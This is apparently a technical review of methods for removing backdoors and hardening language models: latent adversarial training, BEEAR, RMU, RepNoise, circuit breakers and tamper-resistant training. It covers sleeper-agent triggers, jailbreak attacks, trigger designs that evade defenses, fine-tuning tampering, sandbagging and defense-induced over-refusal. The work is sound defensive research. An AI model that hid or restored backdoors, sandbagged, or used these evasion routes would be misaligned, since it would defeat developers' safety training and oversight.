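Iwahana and colleagues point out that part of this similarity may come from the outputs, because two triggers that make a model give the same kind of answer tend to produce similar activations shortly before the answer. This would not stop the method from working against a known kind of misbehavior, but it suggests that the similarity depends on the backdoors sharing a purpose.

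Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, also provide causal evidence that one direction in a model's activations can carry most of a backdoor's effect, though the same direction may also carry something the developer wants to keep. Using known triggers, they computed the average difference between activations with and without the trigger. They then edited the weights of one backdoored model so that its middle and later layers could no longer write along that direction. This cut the backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to 5.5%. It also raised the rate of harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusal. Protecting four refusal directions during the edit reduced this increase to about 6 points.

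### DPO with and without LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the idea on five models from a 2024 competition to find backdoors. The organizers had planted the backdoors through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. To plant a backdoor this way, an attacker adds a trigger to harmful requests and gives high ratings to answers that comply. Each model normally refused harmful requests but complied when they contained its own trigger, such as "SpyL4bb" or "ILoveAppleJuice".

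The researchers assumed that a developer knows roughly what the backdoor does but not what sets it off. They therefore trained on a separate public dataset of harmless and harmful answers and did not use any text that the backdoored models had produced in response to their triggers. The baseline method was DPO, which trained the models to prefer the harmless answers. The LAT version first perturbed the residual stream at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful answer, and then applied DPO with the perturbation in place. The search for the perturbation δ minimized

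−log σ( β log [P(r | f(x) + δ) / P₀(r | x)] − β log [P(c | f(x) + δ) / P₀(c | x)] )

where r and c are again the harmful and harmless answers, P₀ is the probability that a frozen reference model assigns without any perturbation, and β is a constant. The weight update minimized the same expression with r and c exchanged. Both versions ran for 1,024 steps on batches of 16 examples, interleaved with unperturbed DPO on examples of helpfulness.

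A second pair of runs added approximate triggers to the training prompts, using reconstructions by one of the competition's teams. These runs represent a case in which a developer's testers have partly identified the trigger. A reward model from the competition scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows the mean reward with the real trigger present, except in the last column.

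| Trigger | Baseline | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 | 4.33 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 | 4.01 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 | 3.95 |

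DPO without LAT made the fifth backdoor, "CalatheaOrnata", stronger. The reward with the trigger was −12.7 after DPO, with or without approximate triggers, and 2.43 after DPO with both LAT and approximate triggers.

LAT clearly helped and succeeded on models where ordinary preference training had largely failed. It lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. The approximate triggers did little for DPO on two of the four models in the table, but they further improved LAT's results on all four.

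DPO with LAT did not remove the backdoors completely, since adding the trigger still lowered the reward. The drop was 1.1 to 1.7 points for three of the models in the table and 3.9 points for "ILoveAppleJuice". With approximate triggers in training, it shrank to about 0.3 points for the first two models but was still 3.4 points for "ILoveAppleJuice". That backdoor had the mildest effect at the start, so a backdoor's initial strength was a poor guide to how hard it was to remove.

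Developers may be able to obtain approximate triggers without a competition. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on a Llama-2 sleeper agent whose trigger was a deployment tag. The method ranked strings such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, training on near misses sometimes made the model respond more narrowly to the exact trigger, so it is uncertain whether such strings would help as much as the competition team's reconstructions did.

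### BEEAR

Zeng and colleagues built a similar defense, BEEAR, around their finding that a trigger shifts activations in a consistent direction. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a separate perturbation for each prompt, whereas BEEAR searches for a single perturbation that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure" and less likely to refuse across all prompts. BEEAR adds this perturbation to the last five token positions at the ninth of 32 layers. The developer then trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation, and also trains it on ordinary conversations to preserve its helpfulness. Since the developer cannot measure the success rate of an unknown trigger, they stop training when a general helpfulness score levels off.

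The evaluation covered eight backdoored models. In five, fine-tuning had planted triggers that disabled refusal, and these triggers worked on 82.5% to 90.8% of harmful requests. BEEAR reduced the rates to between 0% and 9.2%. Two more models came from the same competition as those in the LAT experiment, and their rates fell from 99.2% to 0.8% and from 95.0% to 2.5%. Their average reward with the trigger present rose from −12.83 to 2.71 and from −7.50 to 2.75, leaving each less than 0.1 points below its average without the trigger.

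Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR with a search over tokens. When the search used 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, matching the real trigger's length and position, it worked about as well as BEEAR but took 22.7 hours instead of 0.1. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, it still worked 79.2% of the time after the token search, compared with 8.3% after BEEAR. The practical advantage of working with activations is that the developer does not have to guess where the trigger goes.

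The eighth model was a reconstruction of the code-writing sleeper agent. With its trigger present, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. With only 17 tasks, that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 16%. The defense also used unusually informative examples of unsafe code, taken from a held-out part of the dataset that had planted the backdoor. A developer who only suspected that a model sometimes wrote bad code would have had less information.

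### Other kinds of trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest "LAT is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", but their experiment supports a narrower claim. All five backdoors had short keyword triggers and made the model comply with harmful requests, the same failure that the training data illustrated. A perturbation that switches off refusal probably resembles the effect of such a trigger quite closely.

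Later tests of BEEAR suggest that its success against keyword triggers does not extend to all triggers. Iwahana and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three backdoors, one at a time, triggered by a random string, a Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. They compared several defenses, including one of their own, which plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. The table gives the share of 99 harmful requests that the model did not refuse when the original trigger was present.

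| Original trigger | No defense | Refusal training | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR was still much better than refusal training, but it left the style backdoor working more than half the time. It did well against the random string, but only while cutting the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. In the original evaluation, BEEAR had completely stopped a backdoor whose trigger was a fixed passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, so the difficulty seems to be that a style is diffuse. The researchers were comparing BEEAR with their own method, so more careful tuning might improve its results.

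Attackers can also design a trigger to evade this kind of defense. Zeng and colleagues suggested that a backdoor with less uniform effects on the activations might escape BEEAR. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a later attack, EmbedX, significantly weakens BEEAR. EmbedX first optimizes its trigger as a continuous vector instead of choosing words.

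Other defenses that do not need the trigger also have a mixed record. Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoors still had average success rates of 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen. CROW, which trains consecutive layers to have similar activations, reduced the rate to 5% on Gemma but only to 63% on Qwen. It also lowered Gemma's measured ability by almost 15%. The rates varied widely between backdoors, from near-complete successes to near-complete failures. The comparison did not include LAT or BEEAR.

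### When the behavior is unknown

Both LAT and BEEAR need examples of the behavior to prevent. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may do little if the developer supplies examples of harmful answers but the attacker trained the model to insert particular web addresses. The search would then find a perturbation that disables refusal, and training would correct a response largely unrelated to the backdoor.

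Dummy backdoors have the same weakness. Iwahana and colleagues got good results when the dummy and the original backdoor had the same purpose. But when the dummy made the model insult the user and the original disabled refusal, removing the dummy did not reliably remove the original.

Bouger and colleagues examined this kind of transfer in more detail by training away one of their eight backdoors at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the French one, as did suppressing the backdoors that changed letter case. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. All eight triggers had the same form, so the difference must come from what the backdoors did or how the model had learned them.

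To explain the pattern, they measured how much each attention head and feed-forward block changed its activations on prompts with a given trigger. They compared the changes caused by removing a different backdoor with those caused by removing the right one, and added up the differences. The smaller this distance, the less of the backdoor remained, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 in four models. A backdoor seemed to stay near full strength until the distance fell below a threshold, and then collapse. Developers cannot use the measure to check for unknown backdoors, because computing it requires the trigger. The results suggest that a vague idea of the bad behavior is sometimes enough because training only has to change the model in nearly the right way, while a wrong idea may achieve nothing.

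Training with the exact trigger may not remove a backdoor if the training examples lack the right context. One defense that Kim and colleagues tested inserts the real trigger into general instructions and trains the model to answer normally. This almost eliminated backdoors that made the model insult users or refuse requests, but backdoors that inserted a secret key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. This is probably because the general instructions seldom asked for code, so the faulty behavior was again mostly missing from training.

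Untargeted LAT needs no such examples, but it sometimes strengthens a backdoor. A developer who cannot test for the backdoor could not tell whether the training had helped.

### Normal answers and remaining mechanisms

A trigger may still influence a model that answers a triggered prompt normally. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) discusses a related case in text classifiers. One way to remove a known backdoor is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the attacker's target label. This lowers that label's score and raises the scores of all the others. The trigger may then produce a different wrong label, so the attack's success rate falls to zero even though the trigger still controls the output.

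The remedy is to compare answers to the same prompt with and without the trigger, as in the last column of the LAT table. Comparing reward model scores captures only part of the difference, because each answer is reduced to one number. The score would change if the trigger began to cause some other kind of harm, but probably not if it began to cause needless refusals, because those are safe.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that made an AI agent misuse its tools, for example by transferring money when internet addresses in a certain range appeared. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, they installed a second backdoor with a known trigger on top of the first. This alone erased the original backdoor in about 56% of cases. In other cases, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's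 action. Training the model to ignore the known trigger and continue its task then reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

The researchers also trained some agents to announce that they had seen the known trigger and then decline the malicious action. These agents still recognized the trigger every time, although they had almost entirely stopped acting on it, so a model can keep recognizing a trigger without carrying out the action once tied to it. Huang and colleagues looked for something similar in an original backdoor, using a method that estimates which words the activations at each layer make more likely. In an agent that again responded normally to its original trigger, words associated with the trigger still appeared among the ten strongest candidates at intermediate layers. This is only one example, and recognizing a trigger does no harm by itself.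 But an attacker who wanted to restore the backdoor might only have to reconnect that recognition to the old action, which could take much less training than planting the backdoor from scratch.

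## Representation rerouting and related ways of redirecting activations

Representation rerouting and related methods compute the training loss directly on a model's activations, whereas latent adversarial training perturbs the activations but computes the loss on the model's answers. The developer picks one or more layers, runs unwanted text through the model, and trains the weights to change the activations at those layers until later layers can no longer use them. A second loss term keeps the activations for ordinary text as they were. The simplest versions do not specify what the model should write instead of the unwanted text, so it often produces gibberish when its activations are disrupted.

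### RMU: a random target

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both the multiple-choice questions on weapons knowledge and an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU needs a "forget" set of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of other text. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. The loss is

L = mean over forget tokens of ‖h′ − c·u‖² + α · mean over retain tokens of ‖h′ − h‖²

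Here h is the original model's activation vector for a token at the chosen layer, and h′ is the corresponding vector in the model being trained. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, drawn once before training starts. The constant c sets the length of the target, and α sets the weight of the retain term. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

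CUT, an earlier version of RMU, subtracted the activations for a prompt calling the model an expert on a topic from those for a prompt calling it a novice, and pushed the activations for the forget text in the resulting direction. On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered the WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and MMLU from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU uses a random direction instead and also lowers WMDP scores with little loss on MMLU, so the direction does not have to be meaningful.

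The target may have to stay the same during training, however. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a method similar to RMU on Zephyr-7B. With a single random vector as the target, the WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every step, unlearning failed because successive updates pulled the activations in conflicting directions and undid one another.

The evidence on whether RMU erases knowledge is mixed. Linear probes trained to read the right answer from the activations did only slightly better than chance. GCG jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but after RMU the model still produced gibberish at step 2,500. That test used only one prompt on biology and one on cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* also concedes that RMU, which changes three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

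*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the activations of all later tokens become distorted. This can only happen if the model still recognizes the subject, which suggests that RMU blocks access to the knowledge rather than erasing it. A crude block would also explain why RMU greatly lowered MMLU scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to its targets.

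Later variants of RMU change the target or restrict the directions in which activations move. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the length of each original activation vector instead of using one fixed length. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) moves activations mainly along the features that matter most for the forget text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that RMU mostly changes activations along their principal directions, where they vary most, and that further training easily reverses these changes. Its variant pushes activations only along the minor directions.

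### RepNoise: making harmful text look like noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed a method for models whose weights an attacker may obtain and fine-tune. Their loss has three parts:

L = (loss on harmless text) − β · (loss on harmful text) + α · (distance of harmful activations from Gaussian noise)

The first part preserves ordinary abilities, and the second makes harmful text less probable. The third pushes each layer's activations on harmful text toward random noise. If those activations had the same random distribution whatever the text was, they would carry no information about it. Later layers could not recover that information, because processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Rosati and colleagues also argue that removing this information makes fine-tuning less likely to restore the harmful behavior.

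They tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on 10,000 harmful questions and answers. At the highest of three learning rates, the original model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the RepNoise model reached only 0.12. A version trained without the noise term reached 0.77, so the noise term was essential. The RepNoise model's MMLU score was one point lower than the original's, and it learned harmless new tasks as well as the original did.

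The protection also depended on changing the early layers. Freezing the first ten layers during RepNoise training made the defense fail completely, while freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference. Linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless inputs less accurately on the RepNoise model than on the original, which suggests that the method removed some information. But harmful and harmless texts remained separable along one of the two main directions of the last layer's activations.

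RepNoise targets fine-tuning, so it did not make jailbreaks harder. It held up when the attacker fine-tuned the model on categories of harm left out of RepNoise's training, but a different dataset of harmful questions could break it, as could higher learning rates combined with more data. Qi and colleagues later found that changing the attack's random seed could be enough to break it.

### How representation rerouting works

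Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended the idea behind RMU from particular subjects to harmful answers in general. Their "circuit breakers" are meant to interrupt a harmful answer while the model is producing it. Unlike RMU, their main method, representation rerouting (RR), displaces activations without specifying where they should end up.

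RR uses two datasets. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful text whose representations RR disrupts. To build it, Zou and colleagues had a model without safety training write harmful requests and answers, and discarded any that closely resembled the test prompts. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's ability to refuse.

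Llama-3 usually refuses harmful requests, which also complicates the circuit-breaker set. A request followed by a harmful answer may activate the refusal mechanism as well as the processes behind the answer, and training on that text could disrupt both. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept only the answers. A harmful answer on its own puts the model in a state more like the one after a successful jailbreak, when refusal has already failed and the model is producing harmful text. Adding text that bypasses refusal in this way reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set reduced it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

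With h and h′ again standing for the original and new activations, the two losses are

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the loss reaches zero once the vectors are perpendicular, and training has no reason to move them further apart. Without ReLU, the loss would be lowest when the vectors were exactly opposite, and flipping the sign of the new vector would restore the original direction.

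The weights of the two losses change during training. At step t of T, the total is

α(1 − t/2T) · rerouting loss + α(t/2T) · retain loss

For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weight of the rerouting loss fell from 10 to 5 while the weight of the retain loss rose from 0 to 5. Early training mainly disrupts harmful activations, and later training puts increasing weight on preserving the others.

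RR freezes the original weights and trains only low-rank adapters (LoRA), pairs of small matrices whose product is added to a much larger weight matrix. Zou and colleagues found that this was more stable than changing the weights directly and better preserved the model's abilities. They placed adapters in layers 0 to 20 and applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

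### What zero loss leaves open

A low rerouting loss does not prove that information is gone, as a toy example shows. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the original model produces (3, 4) for harmful text A and (4, 3) for harmful text B. Before training, h′ equals h, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. The table shows two ways to reduce the loss to zero.

| | Original | After a quarter turn | After merging |
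|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for A | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (−4, 3) |
| Activations for B | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Rerouting loss for each text | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance between A and B | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

After the quarter turn, the loss is zero and each vector is perpendicular to its original. For A, 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. This disrupts the model, since a later layer that computes (3h₁ + 4h₂)/5 would get 5 from A's original vector but 0 from the rotated one. All the information is still there, however. Turning the vector back restores (3, 4) exactly, and a layer that computed (−4h₁ + 3h₂)/5 would get 5 from the rotated vector itself. Merging also gives zero loss, but it destroys the difference between A and B at this layer, though earlier layers may still contain it.

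*Training with Honeypots* (2026), which builds on the same loss, warns of a practical version of this problem, in which a model might learn to shift or obscure its harmful activations without becoming much less likely to produce harmful text.

A real model cannot rotate all its activations, because the retain loss keeps ordinary ones close to their original values. It has to distinguish harmful text from other text and change only the activations on harmful text, possibly in a different way for each input. This can be much harder to undo than the quarter turn. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested models made to answer multiple-choice questions well only when given a password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance. After RR was applied to the activations produced without the password, the same edit made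 performance slightly worse, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original model's, so the ability was still there even though several methods had failed to find it. Ordinary circuit breakers are not trained to keep a password working, so this experiment shows how well RR can hide an ability, but not that it always leaves one intact. Removing the adapters also restored the earlier model, but this would happen whatever they had learned, because the underlying weights never changed.

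### Results on chat models

Zou and colleagues tested RR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows how often the models complied in six of the ten tests, and the average over all ten.

| Attack | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with RR | Mistral | Mistral with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 23.3% |
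| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Perturbed input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Edited activations | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

General ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which grades a model's answers in conversation, Llama-3 went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral from 7.60 to 7.53. The large improvement against prefilling is to be expected, because a prefilled answer puts the model in a state similar to the one produced by the harmful answers used in training. PAIR remained the most successful attack on Mistral.

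R2D2, the version of Mistral adversarially trained against GCG, complied 31.7% of the time on average and scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. It did better than RR against GCG, complying 7.8% of the time, but much worse against most of the other attacks. Since R2D2 also used different training data, the comparison does not show how much of RR's advantage comes from the loss.

Zou and colleagues also applied RR to AI agents and to a model that takes images as well as text. When they altered images to make this model comply with harmful requests, it complied 91.0% of the time without RR and 14.3% with it. A prompt telling the model to avoid harmful answers did not help against the altered images.

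Zou and colleagues compared RR with probes, which are small classifiers they trained on the same data to recognize harmful text from the model's activations. If a probe flagged any token during an answer, the system stopped and returned a refusal. They set the threshold so that this system refused harmless requests about as often as the RR model did. The table gives the average compliance rate over five tests.

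| Defense | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| RR | 3.1% | 11.2% |

RR did best on average, but the probes achieved most of its improvement. A probe leaves the model unchanged, so compliance rates can be low even when no knowledge has been removed. The probes also had an easier test, because the attacks did not try to evade them.

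### Changes in activations and the choice of loss

To check whether RR changed activations as intended, Zou and colleagues gave the RR-trained Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer and compared its activations with the original model's. The activations differed little at layer 5, which comes before the first layer the loss targeted. From layer 10 onward, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations changed sharply while the model was still processing the supplied opening. The activation vectors often grew much longer too, although the loss did not control their length.

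The disruption can also start later. When Zou and colleagues disguised a key word by putting hyphens between its letters, Mistral's activations changed only after it began to generate text. They say that a model under attack commonly begins a harmful answer, then turns to meaningless text before it reveals anything harmful.

Three other losses did worse than the cosine loss on Llama-3. Training failed to converge when the loss pushed activations toward one fixed random vector, as RMU does. It also failed with a new random vector at every step if the vector's entries were centered on zero. Training worked if the entries were all positive, but attacks then succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

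The explanation in *Beyond Forgetting* probably applies here too. If the entries are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, two vectors with many entries have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so successive targets pull in broadly the same direction. Vectors centered on zero are usually almost perpendicular, and their effects cancel.

The RMU loss was sometimes more robust than the cosine loss. On Mistral, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time with the RMU loss and 7.0% with the cosine loss, but the RMU loss reduced the MT-Bench score to 7.1, compared with 7.5 for the cosine loss. The main advantages of the cosine loss are that it trains reliably and does less damage to general ability.

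### Is the defense independent of the attack?

Zou and colleagues call RR "attack-agnostic". They argue that the activations behind a harmful answer do not depend on how an attacker elicits it, so a developer who trains the model to disrupt those activations does not have to anticipate the attack. Attacks that the training never used had low success rates, which supports this argument, though the researchers tuned the method's settings on prebuilt attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set.

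The argument depends on the training examples covering the activations from which the model can produce harmful answers. When Zou and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama-3 on six categories of harm, protection against a tested category depended largely on how similar it was to the training category. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, gave wider protection than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. An attack might also produce a harmful answer through activations unlike those the training examples produce, and the loss does not prevent this.

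*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) found that the original evaluation had overestimated RR's robustness to perturbed input embeddings. The paper notes that undefended models also fail under this attack, and that the attack is unrealistic against closed models. Zou and colleagues likewise call it an "unrealistically strong" threat. This is a reasonable defense of RR for a hosted chat model, whose users can send only text or images, but not for a model that anyone can download, because whoever runs the model can change the input embeddings.

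For attacks that use only text, the quality of the answers matters as well as the success rate. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) discusses REINFORCE, a newer attack that HarmBench's grader often scored as successful against circuit breakers. Many of the answers began to stutter partway through, which made them mostly unusable, so a grader that counts them as successes makes RR look weaker than it is.

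In the test by Che and colleagues, prompts recovered almost none of the lost WMDP score and tampering recovered most of it, which fits this pattern of good protection against text attacks and poor protection against attacks with deeper access. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise found that tampering could make every model they tested highly harmful, including one trained with RR and one trained with its contrastive successor.

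### Contrastive successors

Simko and colleagues based that successor on the observation that the RR loss is a simple contrastive loss. Contrastive learning trains a model to place similar items close together and dissimilar items at least some margin apart. If the distance between two activation vectors is 1 − cos(h, h′) and the margin is 1, the penalty for being too close is max(0, 1 − (1 − cos(h, h′))), which simplifies to the rerouting loss, ReLU(cos(h, h′)).

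RR moves each harmful activation vector away from its original, but does not separate the new harmful vectors from the new harmless ones or bring the harmful vectors together. In the toy example, both the quarter turn and the merged solution satisfy RR. Simko and colleagues prefer something closer to merging, because a model whose harmful activations are all alike cannot easily give a detailed answer to each request. An intermediate method, RepBend, also draws harmful activations together, but its loss can fall without limit, so developers have to choose carefully when to stop training.

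The new method uses a triplet loss. For harmful text, it is

ReLU(d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

where d measures distance and p is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. The loss reaches zero when the new vector is closer to that average than to its original by at least the margin m. A similar term keeps harmless activations near their originals and away from the harmful average.

Simko and colleagues also borrowed from latent adversarial training. Plain harmful requests may produce only refusals, and the activations during a refusal contain little information about dangerous behavior. They therefore inserted a small network at a randomly chosen layer and trained it to make the model give harmful answers. They then trained the defense on the resulting activations and periodically retrained the small network as the model changed.

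They report that the combined method improves on earlier defenses of this kind. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of embedding attacks from 29% to 5% and of REINFORCE combined with GCG from 14% to 0%. Because the method changes both the loss and the harmful examples, these figures do not show how much each change contributed. Even after harmful activations are brought together, the model may still hold the underlying knowledge in earlier layers or in weights that the disrupted computation no longer uses.

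### Excessive refusal

RR makes models somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. Zou and colleagues measured this on 500 nontoxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. By comparison, R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests, and the commercial model Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%.

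WildChat is a fairly easy test because most everyday requests do not resemble harmful ones. XSTest, where refusals rose sharply after LAT, would be harder, but Zou and colleagues had included it in the retain set. A good score on it would therefore be weak evidence of how the model handles other harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Simko and colleagues try to limit the side effects with a KL penalty on harmless text. *Training with Honeypots* adds a similar penalty to circuit breakers to reduce excessive refusal. Such a penalty can only preserve behavior on the kinds of text it covers, so developers still need borderline harmless requests in the retain set and a separate set of them for testing.

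## Tamper-resistant training: simulating the attacker's fine-tuning

Representation rerouting protects a model well against prompts, but someone who holds the weights can keep training it. Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for this. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, measures how much of the unwanted behavior returns, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same fine-tuning would restore less of it.

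### The attacker

The threat is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Whoever runs such a model can turn off its filters, and no company sees the prompts. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker can change the weights in any way but has limited computing power. The attacker might fine-tune for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, but will not use a significant fraction of the compute needed for pretraining, because with that much they could train their own model without safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states a similar aim, that removing a safeguard should take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

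A defense needs two scores, one for safety after an attack and one for general ability before it. The second is necessary because a model whose weights had been overwritten with noise would get a perfect safety score despite having no general ability.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a safeguard, so a defense that a skilled attacker could defeat may still prevent accidents. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a model with search tools can retrieve harmful information it never learned, and that no tamper-resistant safeguard yet addresses this.

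### Self-destructing models

The idea of training against simulated fine-tuning came from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to make a model so costly to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch, while keeping it useful for other tasks. This is close to the definition of removal used here, and they gave it a formula:

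data advantage = (best score after fine-tuning the released model on n examples) − (best score after fine-tuning a randomly initialized model on the same n examples)

"Best" means the attacker may search over fine-tuning settings in both cases. Pretraining normally gives a model a large advantage, and the goal is to reduce that advantage to zero or below for the harmful task.

Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) borrows from meta-learning, which trains a model to do well after some further training. MLAC reverses that aim for the harmful task. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the task for several steps. An outer loop then changes the starting weights to raise the attacker's loss after those steps, while keeping the loss on a desired task low. On a yes-or-no task, a model could achieve a high loss by always giving the wrong answer, but an attacker could then reverse its answers.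 MLAC therefore applies the best linear correction to the model's outputs before computing the attacker's loss.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The model had to keep recognizing people's professions but resist learning to identify their gender. The attacker tried 50 combinations of settings and could train for up to 1,000 steps. After MLAC training with 16 simulated steps, the attacked model identified gender about as well as a randomly initialized one, regardless of the amount of data. Without the inner loop that simulates the attack, the method made no visible difference. The experiment tested only one yes-or-no task, and the method requires the developer to identify the harmful task in advance and collect data for it.

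### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues developed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also adapted MLAC to the same model, but this lowered the model's general accuracy from about 68% to between 36% and 49%.

TAR first applies an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to resist tampering. For weapons knowledge, this safeguard was "random mapping", a method similar to RMU. It assigns each token in the vocabulary its own random vector and pushes the activations on weapons-related text toward those vectors, whereas RMU uses one vector for all tokens.

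Training then repeats the following steps, 750 times in the weapons experiments:

1. Fine-tune the model for 64 steps on text that an attacker might use.
2. At intervals along the way, for example every fourth step, compute a tamper-resistance loss on separate text about the same subject. This loss is low if the safeguard is still working.
3. Compute a retain loss on ordinary text, using the weights from before the attack.
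4. Return to those weights and update them to lower both losses.

For biosecurity, the simulated attacks used three kinds of training data and two learning rates. Measuring the loss at intervals makes one 64-step attack serve as a set of attacks of different lengths, which saves a great deal of computation. The full objective is

min over θ of λ₁ · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

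where L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The retain loss adds the usual loss for predicting text to the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had after the initial safeguard.

Step 4 depends on how a change in the starting weights affects the loss after the attack. Calculating this exactly would require differentiating through all 64 steps of fine-tuning, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead writes the attacked weights as θ + Δ, where Δ is the total change from the attack, and treats Δ as a constant. The program can then compute an ordinary gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

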